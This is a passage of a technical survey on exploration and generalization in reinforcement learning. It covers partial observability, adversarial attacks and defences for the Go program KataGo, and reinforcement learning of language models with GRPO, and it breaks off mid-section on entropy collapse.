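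The agent's own actions are part of its history, so a settled policy limits which histories can occur. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action can produce at most 25 of the 50 two-observation histories and 125 of the 500 three-observation histories. The share halves with each additional step, so the agent may visit every state regularly and still lack experience of most histories. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that in partially observable environments, wider coverage of histories should help in the same way that wider coverage of states did in Four Rooms, though they don't formalize the argument.

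### Bias and overfitting

In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) studied how much an agent should remember when it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They split the agent's loss into one part that comes from remembering too little and another from having too little data for what it remembers.

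Let π\* be the best policy for an agent that can use the full history. Let π_D be the policy the agent learns from its data D with a particular summary, and π_∞ the one it would learn with the same summary from unlimited data. If V is the expected return, then

V(π\*) − V(π_D) = [V(π\*) − V(π_∞)] + [V(π_∞) − V(π_D)].

The first bracket is the asymptotic bias, which no amount of data would remove. The second bracket, averaged over the data sets the agent might have received, is the overfitting.

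The bias depends on how much the summary leaves out. From the full history H, one can calculate the probability b(s|H) that the environment is in each hidden state s. The summary φ(H) gives a possibly different probability, b_φ(s|φ(H)). Let ε be the largest value, over all histories, of

Σ |b_φ(s|φ(H)) − b(s|H)|,

where the sum runs over the hidden states. If the full history shows for certain that the state is A, while the summary leaves A and B equally likely, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the summary loses nothing relevant, ε is 0. With rewards between 0 and R_max, François-Lavet and colleagues prove that

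bias ≤ 2εR_max/(1 − γ)³.

The overfitting depends on C, the number of cases that the summary distinguishes. If there are |A| actions and the data contain n independent samples of every combination of case and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

overfitting ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2C|A|^(1+C)/δ)/(2n)).

The number of cases matters because an agent with C cases and |A| actions has |A|^C possible policies. With two actions, that is 32 policies for five cases and about 10¹⁵ for 50. With more policies, a poor one is more likely to look best in the data by luck.

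With five possible observations, two actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is 9.5 if the agent remembers one observation, 43 if it remembers two and 357 if it remembers three. To keep the bound constant, n has to grow in proportion to the logarithm, and the number of case-action pairs grows as well. The table shows how much data this takes, relative to an agent that remembers only the current observation.

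| Observations remembered | Cases | Samples per case-action pair | Data in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 500 | 38 | 3,800 |

These ratios come from the bound, and an actual agent may need much less data. François-Lavet and colleagues call both bounds loose. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's expected return can be more than 20 below that of the best policy. The overfitting bound for three observations falls below 20 only with about 286 million samples, and the bias bound falls below 20 only if ε is below 0.00125. A neural network may also treat similar histories alike, so it doesn't have to learn each one separately.

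The overfitting bound assumes that the data contain every case with every action, which is too optimistic for an agent that has explored poorly. If any case-action pair is missing, n is zero and the bound is infinite.

### Random environments and a microgrid

To see the trade-off in practice, François-Lavet and colleagues generated 50 random POMDPs with five hidden states, five observations and two actions. In each state, the agent had a 50% chance of receiving the matching observation and otherwise received one of the other four. The data sets contained between 2 and 5,000 runs of 100 steps each. The researchers used these data to estimate the rewards and transitions for each case, calculated the best policy for those estimates, and tested it in the true environment.

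With only a few runs, agents that remembered one observation did best. With more data, remembering two observations became best, and then three. A longer memory spreads the same data over more case-action pairs. Five runs contain 500 steps, an average of 50 for each pair if the agent remembers one observation and five if it remembers two. If it remembers three, there are 1,000 pairs, so at least half of them cannot appear in the data.

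Small data sets also made the results depend heavily on luck. In one POMDP, the researchers trained 50 policies that remembered two observations, each policy on a different set of five runs. The best policy had an expected return of 42, the median 33 and the worst 28.

DQNs overfit less than the table-based method, losing less performance when data were scarce, although longer histories still made them overfit more. Lowering the discount factor during training also reduced overfitting on small data sets, because an agent that looks less far ahead accumulates fewer errors. Lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.9 cuts the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the overfitting bound from 400 to 100. With plenty of data, the lower discount factor hurt performance because it makes the agent neglect later rewards. The discount factor had a smaller effect than the history length.

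All these data came from random actions, and the agent could not collect more. The experiment therefore measures the harm from scarce data and does not compare methods of exploration. If anything, it understates the problem for an agent that collects its own data, because random actions give every possible history some chance of occurring.

François-Lavet and colleagues then tested a more realistic task, running the electricity supply of a house with solar panels, a battery and a hydrogen store. Every hour, the agent decides whether to make hydrogen from electricity, make electricity from hydrogen or do neither. Each kilowatt-hour of demand it fails to meet costs 2 euros. The agent observes recent consumption, recent solar production and the battery's charge. A longer record of production lets it partly infer the season, the time of day and the weather to come, which it does not observe.

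The agent trained on one year of solar data from a household in Belgium. The researchers used a second year to choose the best version of its network and a third to test that version. To make the data scarcer without shortening training, they divided each season into as many as 16 blocks and filled the season with copies of one block. With 16 blocks, the agent trained on a full year made from less than a week of real data per season.

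A short history again worked better when data were scarce, and a longer one when data were plentiful. The agent always trained on about a year's worth of hours, so the difference came from how varied those hours were. No exploration method could have supplied the missing variety, because the agent's actions don't affect the weather. In this respect the microgrid is more like Procgen, where the agent has too few levels, than like the five-by-five grid.

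François-Lavet and colleagues recommend choosing the history length by testing on data held back from training, as they did with the second year. This test has the usual weakness of held-back data in reinforcement learning. If a settled policy collected all the data, the histories missing from the training data are also missing from the held-back data.

### Histories that never occurred in training

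Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the missing histories directly. Suppose an agent acts optimally in every history it has seen and arbitrarily in all others. Let u be the share of its time that it spends in unseen histories, with later steps discounted. They prove that its loss is then at most

uR_max/(1 − γ)².

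With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that spends 1% of its time in unseen histories could lose up to 4 points of return out of a possible 20. Above 5%, the bound on this loss exceeds 20, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

They also estimate how u depends on the number of cases. If training and testing spread the agent's time over C cases in independent random proportions, the expected share of test time in cases that T training steps missed is

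(C − 1)/(T + C − 1).

After 1,000 steps, this is 0.4% for 5 cases, 4.7% for 50 and 33% for 500. The assumption is crude, since how a real agent spends its time depends on its policy and environment. But the figures show how a longer memory can turn a familiar situation into an unseen one.

Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate this with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches an infinite grid for a hidden goal without ever observing its own position. After each move it learns only whether it has come closer ("warm") or moved away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the hardest test.

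The researchers listed every history that could occur from the training starts within a fixed number of steps, and recorded how often each move was optimal after it. They did this instead of training the agent by trial and error, so sampling luck did not affect the results. If a test history was not on the list, the agent moved at random.

An agent that remembered four steps made the fewest mistakes. One or two steps were too few to work out the direction of the goal. With more than four, performance fell because some histories were missing from the list. When its history was on the list, the agent still rarely chose a wrong move. A long history of moves near the goal almost identifies the agent's position, so what the agent learned from it applied only near the goal. A four-step history gave little more than the direction of the goal, which is just as useful 50 steps from it.

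A second example has the same structure as the T-maze. The agent sees a sign pointing left or right, then sees nothing until it reaches the goal. An agent that remembers only the sign finds the goal from any distance. An agent that looks up its entire history soon does no better than random moves as routes get longer, because histories of five or ten steps never occurred in training. This agent still remembers the sign, unlike the PPO agents in the T-maze, which failed because they stopped using the colour. It fails because it also treats the number of empty observations since the sign as important.

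These results come from tabular methods, which treat every new history as completely unfamiliar. A neural network might learn by itself that the empty observations don't matter. Mustakim and Lehnert assume that the summary is given and leave learning a good one to future work.

### Different places that look the same

Unlike an unfamiliar history, which differs from those the agent knows, a new state sometimes produces a familiar observation. In Key2Door, for example, the square near the door looked the same whether or not the agent had the key.

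Hidden state can mislead exploration methods that reward novelty. Suppose a maze has two identical corridors and the agent has walked down one of them 100 times. If it counts observations, its novelty bonus on first entering the other corridor is only a tenth of what it should be. The ensembles in EDE and ExpGen have the same weakness, because networks that receive the same input as before will disagree no more than before. Memory solves the problem only if the routes to the two corridors looked different and the agent still remembers the difference.

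*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) measured how much such confusion reduces the performance of simulated robots. The agents first learn from recorded movements without rewards. The researchers then specify a task, such as walking or running, by attaching rewards to a small sample of the recordings, and the agent must perform it without further training. Hidden information can cause errors at both stages. The agent may misidentify its current state and so mispredict the effects of its actions, or misidentify which states earned the rewards and so pursue the wrong task.

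The experiments covered three robots, each with two kinds of disturbance. One added random noise to the observations. The other replaced the observation with zeros 20% of the time, so that all states looked the same then. In five of the six cases, agents without memory scored less than half as much as an agent that saw the true state. Adding a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from step to step, raised the scores in every case. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, the scores came close to those of the agent that saw the true state.

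A simpler kind of memory, which gave the agent its last four observations and actions, was less reliable. It helped on two of the robots, but on the third it made the scores worse than having no memory. Transformers, the newer type of network behind most language models, also did worse than the recurrent network as the agent's memory, and training collapsed when they processed the histories in every part of the agent.

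Jeen and colleagues used recordings from a highly exploratory policy so that poor coverage would not affect the results. The losses therefore come from hidden information alone. The researchers expect their method to struggle with narrower data, such as recordings from a robot that could move only in limited ways, but did not test this.

### Exploring without seeing the result

Exploration can become much harder when the agent cannot see its mistakes. In the original combination lock, the agent sees when a wrong move has sent it back to the beginning, so a directed agent can open a 20-move lock within 230 steps. In a harder version, a wrong move leads to a dead end that looks exactly like the right path. Each attempt ends after 20 moves, and the agent receives a reward only if all of them were correct.

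A failed attempt now rules out only one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences and doesn't show which move was wrong. If the correct sequence was chosen at random, even an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million steps. No exploration method can do better, and each move added to the lock doubles the number of attempts. The exponential time is therefore a property of the task, whereas in the fully observed lock it was caused by random exploration.

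Even a weak clue changes this. Suppose a light turns green after 60% of the moves on the right path and after 40% of those in the dead end. The agent can then find the sequence one move at a time. It repeats the part it already knows, tries one of the two possible next moves and notes the light. After about 350 repetitions, it can identify the right move with less than a 0.1% chance of error, so the whole lock takes about 7,000 attempts. The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the lock's length.

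A weaker clue also requires more repetitions. If the light were green 51% and 49% of the time, the agent would need a hundred times as many, or 700,000 attempts. For a lock of 20 moves, that is worse than trying every sequence.

Exploration also becomes manageable if a short history is always enough to identify the state. The agent can then count visits to short histories as it would count visits to states. With five possible observations and two possible actions, there are 500 histories made up of three observations and the two actions between them. That is many more than five cases to explore, but far fewer than a million.

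Measurements of this effect in larger tasks are scarce. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) present the POBAX benchmark, which includes mazes, simulated robots and a version of Battleship in which the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. They selected tasks in which agents do better with more information about the state. The three types of agent with memory that they trained all did better than an agent that used only its current observation, but worse than agents with more information.

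Tao and colleagues left out a third maze because it was too difficult for all three. In that maze, the agent sees only a small area in front of it and receives a reward only when it reaches a goal whose position changes. Tao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of working out where the agent is, exploring, and learning from rare rewards. This fits the lock example, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from exploration.

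### Explore-Go in a first-person maze

Exploration can still help in a partially observable environment of moderate size. Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go in a maze from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. Explore-Go begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration. The agent saw the maze in the first person and had to find a green vest. The vest was in one of four places in training and one of 14 others in the test. The agent could not move the vest, so every test state was unreachable in training.

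Both the ordinary agent and the one with Explore-Go used a recurrent version of PPO. The exploring phase lasted up to 200 steps of an episode that could last 525. A separate agent controlled this phase and earned rewards for reaching situations unlike those it had already seen in the same episode. When the phase ended, the researchers cleared the main agent's memory, so its history began where the exploring had stopped.

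Over 20 seeds, the two agents performed about equally well in training, but the one with Explore-Go did significantly better in testing. A likely reason is that it started training from more varied places and so experienced more varied histories. An agent with only four possible goals can do well by memorizing how to reach each one. Starting from many parts of the maze makes memorizing harder and gives the agent more practice in finding its way.

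The test does not isolate that explanation, because the ordinary agent had only its algorithm's default exploration, without the novelty bonus it had in Four Rooms, and the researchers did not measure which histories either agent had covered. The result does show that Explore-Go can also help agents that do not see the whole state.

### When hiding information helps

Hiding information from an agent can help it generalize. In "hot and cold", an agent that observed its position could learn the best move for each square near the goal without learning what to do on squares further away. The agent that observed only "warm" and "cold" had to learn a rule that works anywhere. The Procgen results in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, where some information was hidden from the human demonstrators, also suggest that hiding information can help.

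An agent with memory can also work out hidden facts during the test, as the agent that tried one locked door after another did. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that have to infer such facts with agents that are given them. In the Ball-in-Cup task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and gravity and the length of the string vary. In the Walker task, a two-legged robot has to walk, and gravity and the strength of its motors vary.

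DALI adds to Dreamer's learned model of the environment a network that learns to predict the next observation from a short stretch of recent history. To predict well, this network has to extract information about gravity and the other hidden quantities. The comparison agents used the same kind of model but received the true values of these quantities as input.

All the agents did well in Ball-in-Cup when the test values lay within the training range, with scores from 0.92 to 0.95. The table shows their scores for values outside that range. Gravity, for example, varied between 4.9 and 14.7 in training and went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 in the test. Each score in the table is for the better of two versions of the method.

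| Task | What the agent observes | Infers the hidden values | Receives the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup | Measurements | 0.372 | 0.278 |
| Ball-in-Cup | Images | 0.273 | 0.242 |
| Walker | Measurements | 0.781 | 0.749 |
| Walker | Images | 0.758 | 0.777 |

The agents that inferred the hidden values did better in three of the four comparisons. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true values overfit to those they saw in training. Such an agent's network has never received a gravity of 19.6 as input, but a ball that falls faster than usual may still resemble something that an agent inferring gravity has seen. The advantage was clear only in Ball-in-Cup with measurements, and even there the agent scored far below the 0.95 it reached within the training range. When only one of the two quantities was outside the range, the agents with the true values did better in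 both tasks with images.

DALI also had an extra network and an extra training objective, so the comparison does not show that withholding the values caused the improvement. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In two simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that a recurrent agent that saw only its joint positions outperformed an agent without memory that saw the complete state. The complete state contained at least as much information, so the difference must have come from the network or from how it learned.

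Jeen and colleagues found a similarly surprising result when they trained agents on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at 2 times the usual values. On two of the three robots, the agent with memory slightly outperformed a fully informed agent trained on data from the doubled setting. The researchers think the fully informed agent had poorer data because the exploration policy used to collect it could not easily move the heavier robots and so covered fewer states.

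## Go: superhuman programs in unusual positions

In Go, both players see the whole board and know the exact rules. The best programs play far better than any human and have trained on tens of millions of games. Yet since 2022, researchers have repeatedly beaten them with opponents that lose to human amateurs. These defeats suggest that agents can fail in unusual situations even when they don't lack information, skill or data.

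### How self-play narrows its own data

Players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A player can sometimes save a surrounded group by capturing some of the stones around it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

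Most of the experiments used KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code at the time. Its neural network has a policy output, which gives each possible move a probability P, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search. Each visit of the search walks from the current position down a tree of continuations. On KataGo's own turns it chooses the move c with the highest value of

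V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)),

and on the opponent's turns it chooses by the same principle from the opponent's side. The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the tree, which the network then evaluates. V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after move c, n(c) is the number of visits to them, N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and α is a constant.

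This resembles the UCB rule from the five-by-five grid, except that the bonus is proportional to P(c). An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus one thousandth the size of the bonus for an untried move with a probability of 0.1. Because the bonus grows with the square root of N, the search needs a million times as many visits to give the less likely move the same bonus.

KataGo learns by self-play. It plays both sides of a game and favours the moves that its search visited most. Training then adjusts the network's policy output to match those visits and its value output to predict the winner. The program improves because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. But this cycle also narrows the training data. If the network gives a move a low probability, the search rarely visits it, KataGo rarely plays it, and the next version of the network gives it a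 low probability too. Because both sides use the same network, they also share its errors. If the network wrongly evaluates a group as safe, neither side attacks or defends it, so the game never reveals the mistake.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had played about 57 million training games. They built on a 2020 study in which Gleave and others had trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had also learned by self-play. Those robots performed below human level, so they may have lost because they lacked skill, an explanation that does not apply to KataGo.

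The attacking program learned much as KataGo had, with three changes:

1. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan around KataGo's mistakes. It could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.
3. It started from random weights and faced stronger opponents as it improved, first later and later versions of KataGo and then the latest version with more and more search.

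The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo then passed, even though the rules it had trained on gave it no points for the area around those stones. At its last move before passing, it predicted that it would win by an average of 135 points, but it was about to lose by 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that such games were too unlike KataGo's self-play games for its network to judge them.

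They stopped this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and then trained a new attacker. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the new attacker won all of its 1,000 games when KataGo did not search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At more than 128 visits per move, KataGo already surpasses the best human players. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% when it used 10 million.

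The attacker was still a poor player. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. The attacker beat KataGo only by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudged.

### Rings of stones

The second attacker sets up a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game. For most of this time, KataGo can easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

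Wang and colleagues checked that the ring shape itself caused the error. They took positions with a ring and swapped or moved one or two stones to break it, without changing which groups were safe or what the best move was. Breaking the ring made many versions of KataGo evaluate the position very differently. Like switching the colour in the T-maze, this test isolates the feature the network responds to.

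Rings are very uncommon in normal games. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and cannot detect when that information has gone all the way round the ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though it still predicted their replies with KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied its games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have since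 used rings to beat several more Go programs.

A person repeated the attack from a description, so it can't depend on an exact sequence of moves. The weakness must therefore cover a whole family of positions. Several separately trained programs have the same weakness.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Wu had written many of these positions by hand. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

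Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further, along with two others. They trained a new attacker against each defended program.

Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, one new attacker used a different kind of ring, and another found a weakness that did not involve rings. In this second attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an attacker's group that had seemed lost survives. This information was available to KataGo's network, which receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

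KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker further, using the equivalent of another 293 days on one graphics processor. The attacker learned to build larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

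The second defence trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it could beat the new KataGo or the round's computing budget ran out. Of KataGo's training games, 18% were against attackers and the rest were self-play. With a modest amount of search, the final version won the vast majority of its games against each attacker it had trained against. It remained clearly superhuman, though slightly weaker than the original in normal play. But the last round's attacker, which it had not trained against, beat it in more than half of their games at 4,096 visits, and two attackers trained separately also found weaknesses.

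The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, but an attacker using rings beat it in 78% of games.

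The table gives the new attackers' win rates by the number of visits the defender used for each move. A dash marks a setting for which Tseng and colleagues list no result. The third column gives the computing power used to train the attacker relative to that used for the defender. This ratio is high for the transformer because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the others trained for more than 20,000.

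| Defender | Attack | Attacker's training | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last-round attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with many exposed stones | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
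| After nine rounds | Ring, after passing at the start | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Transformer | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

All three defences made attacks harder, but none made the programs nearly as robust as a human player. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could almost always avoid losing to any of these attacks.

### Is the network to blame?

The transformer experiment counts against the idea that convolution causes the error. At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, even though that attacker had never trained against it. In an 11 × 11 position that contained a ring and that Black should win, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 2%. A board that small should not require an especially deep network, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a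 much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a hybrid of the two designs that resisted rings better than a convolutional network of similar size but did not resist them completely.

KataGo itself has since moved in this direction. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo's new transformer network is significantly stronger and makes fewer errors in complicated fights. KataGo's update log records that the project also began using another new large network for self-play in April 2026. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the current networks resist newly trained attackers. Greater strength alone is weak evidence that they do, because when Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and a convolutional network at successive stages of training, both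 became more vulnerable to rings as they became stronger.

### Is the search to blame?

KataGo loses every game to the ring attacker when it plays without search, so the error must begin in its network. This doesn't explain why search fails to correct the error.

One reason is that the search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore. While all moves appear equally good, it divides its visits roughly in proportion to P, the probability the network gives each move. If the network gives each move in an eight-move line a probability of 10%, the line gets about one visit in 100 million. The search has to follow such a line almost to its end, because KataGo's estimate often changes only just before the capture.

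More search helps, but an attacker can adapt by setting its trap earlier. Wang and colleagues chose ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, its last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When a more experienced attacker faced KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

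The limits of search explain some attacks better than others. The gift attack always takes effect within a few moves, so a somewhat longer search finds it, and the attack rarely works beyond about 1,000 visits. Two of the attacks on the nine-round defender also nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits. A ring can stay in danger for much longer before the capture, so the attacker has more moves in which to hide the threat.

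### Are missing positions to blame?

Three results suggest that the network evaluates these positions poorly because they were rare in its training data. The first comes from the passing attack. Just before the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically off by about 223 points, while the attacker's much smaller network, which had trained on such games, was off by about two. A network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions if it trains on them.

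Second, KataGo quickly learned to resist each known attack. It used the same kind of network and search, and only a small share of its starting positions were new.

The third example involves a human player rather than a trained attacker. The Flying Dagger is a notoriously difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo played badly. Wu fixed this by adding positions from the sequence to its training, and KataGo now starts 14% of its self-play games from positions that rarely arise in normal self-play. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions when they trained their transformer. The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early advantage and won. In a second game, he agreed to avoid the sequence, and the transformer won.

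These are failures of exploration within a single environment, since two copies of KataGo could have built a ring together at any time. Tseng and colleagues likewise consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore.

But a lack of data on rings in general cannot be the whole explanation, because by the end of the nine rounds the defender had seen a great many rings and still misjudged new ones. It had not simply forgotten the earlier attacks, since its training data still included games from every round and it still beat the earlier attackers. Instead, what it learned about some rings did not carry over reliably to others.

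### Exploration directed by an opponent

Training against an attacker is a form of exploration in which the attacker chooses the positions to explore. A novelty bonus would help little in Go, since almost every position after the opening is new and most new positions pose no special difficulty. The attacker is rewarded only for winning, so it learns to reach the positions that KataGo handles badly.

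The attacker also reaches positions that good play avoids. To build a ring, it has to give up most of the board for a gain that may come a hundred moves later. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo's own weights, its win rate did not improve in 50 million training steps. The original attacker, which started from random weights, also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days but then suddenly found a method that worked. Habits of strong play may have kept the attacker that started from KataGo's weights from making the sacrifices that a ring requires.

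The disadvantage is that once an attacker has found one weakness, its training doesn't push it to find a second. The ring attacker trained against the December 2023 version made almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. A defender that trains on thousands of these games sees little variety. It can learn to recognize that shape without learning to count the liberties of a ring, much as the agent on the coloured cross could rely on the background while it kept to the best routes. This would explain why changes to the attack were enough to beat the defender again, even though a person who understands one ring attack can defend against them all.

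Wu had tried to prevent such shortcuts. His hand-written positions included the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn what mattered. These positions worked against the original attacker but left gaps that new attackers could exploit.

Training against a wider range of attackers gave some broader protection. The defender had never trained against the ring attacker from the December 2023 tests, but it improved steadily against it over the first four of the nine rounds, then stopped improving. That attacker won only 5% of games against the final defender. The attacker from the last round beat the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The nine attackers may have covered more kinds of ring than the positions in KataGo's own training, but the two attackers compared here may also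 have differed in strength. Neither result measures protection against the gift attack, which worked only against recent versions of KataGo and which even extensive practice with rings would probably not prevent.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them (5,114 GPU-days versus 282). Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing ways to train many different attackers with less computation. Another option is to replace self-play with methods that train against a population of strategies, which might find weaknesses like the ring without a separate attack.

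Ordinary training may already cover enough positions on very small boards. Wu considers 8 × 8 Go tentatively solved, since KataGo can list most of the best opening lines. None of the ring or gift attacks worked on boards smaller than 11 × 11, perhaps partly because a ring needs space. For the full board, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely, but they do not estimate how large it would have to be.

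## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The main use of reinforcement learning today is to train language models to solve problems and carry out tasks on computers. In pretraining, a language model first learns from a huge collection of existing text to predict how text continues. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model using answers the model itself writes. As in self-play, the model's habits determine what data it learns from, but here the model already has strong and often useful habits when reinforcement learning begins.

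### Text as a decision process

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This process is an MDP. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. The reward is usually 0 until the answer ends, then 1 if an automatic checker accepts it and 0 if not. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

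The state is the text, so the model observes all of it. The states form a tree, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also discusses describing mathematical reasoning this way. Only one path leads to each state, because different texts never turn into the same text. Counting visits to states is therefore almost useless, and some methods instead give a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely reached.

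Each question is one context of a contextual MDP. The model cannot turn one question into another by choosing different tokens, so a new question is always unreachable in training. A model can therefore try too few solutions to each training question, be trained on too few questions, or both.

Pretraining makes exploration feasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program that picked tokens at random would write a particular 20-token solution once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 writes it in 1.2% of attempts. But the habits a model learns in pretraining also limit its search. If a solution needs five unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, it finds the solution once in ten billion attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe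 pretrained habits as both a help and a hindrance. Most departures from these habits produce nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already writes.

### Learning from groups of answers

Many of these systems learn with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes G answers, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
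2. The checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule, taken from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

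Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. If seven answers are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65, so a correct answer has a much larger effect when correct answers are rare.

If all eight answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This usually happens with very hard questions. With eight answers per group, a solution with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 7.7% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.001 in about 0.8%. Groups of 32 raise these figures to 27.5% and 3.2%, but take four times as much computation.

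Some versions discard groups with identical rewards and sample others until the batch is full. This avoids wasting updates, but it doesn't find solutions to the problems on which every attempt failed, because those groups are discarded too.

Training can also favour one correct solution over another. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 50% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods receive the same advantage, but the common one appears in ten times as many answers. If the policy is a simple choice among these three outcomes, the basic policy-gradient update raises the score that determines the common method's probability ten times as fast as the rare method's score, so the rare method falls further behind.

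### Entropy collapse

Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

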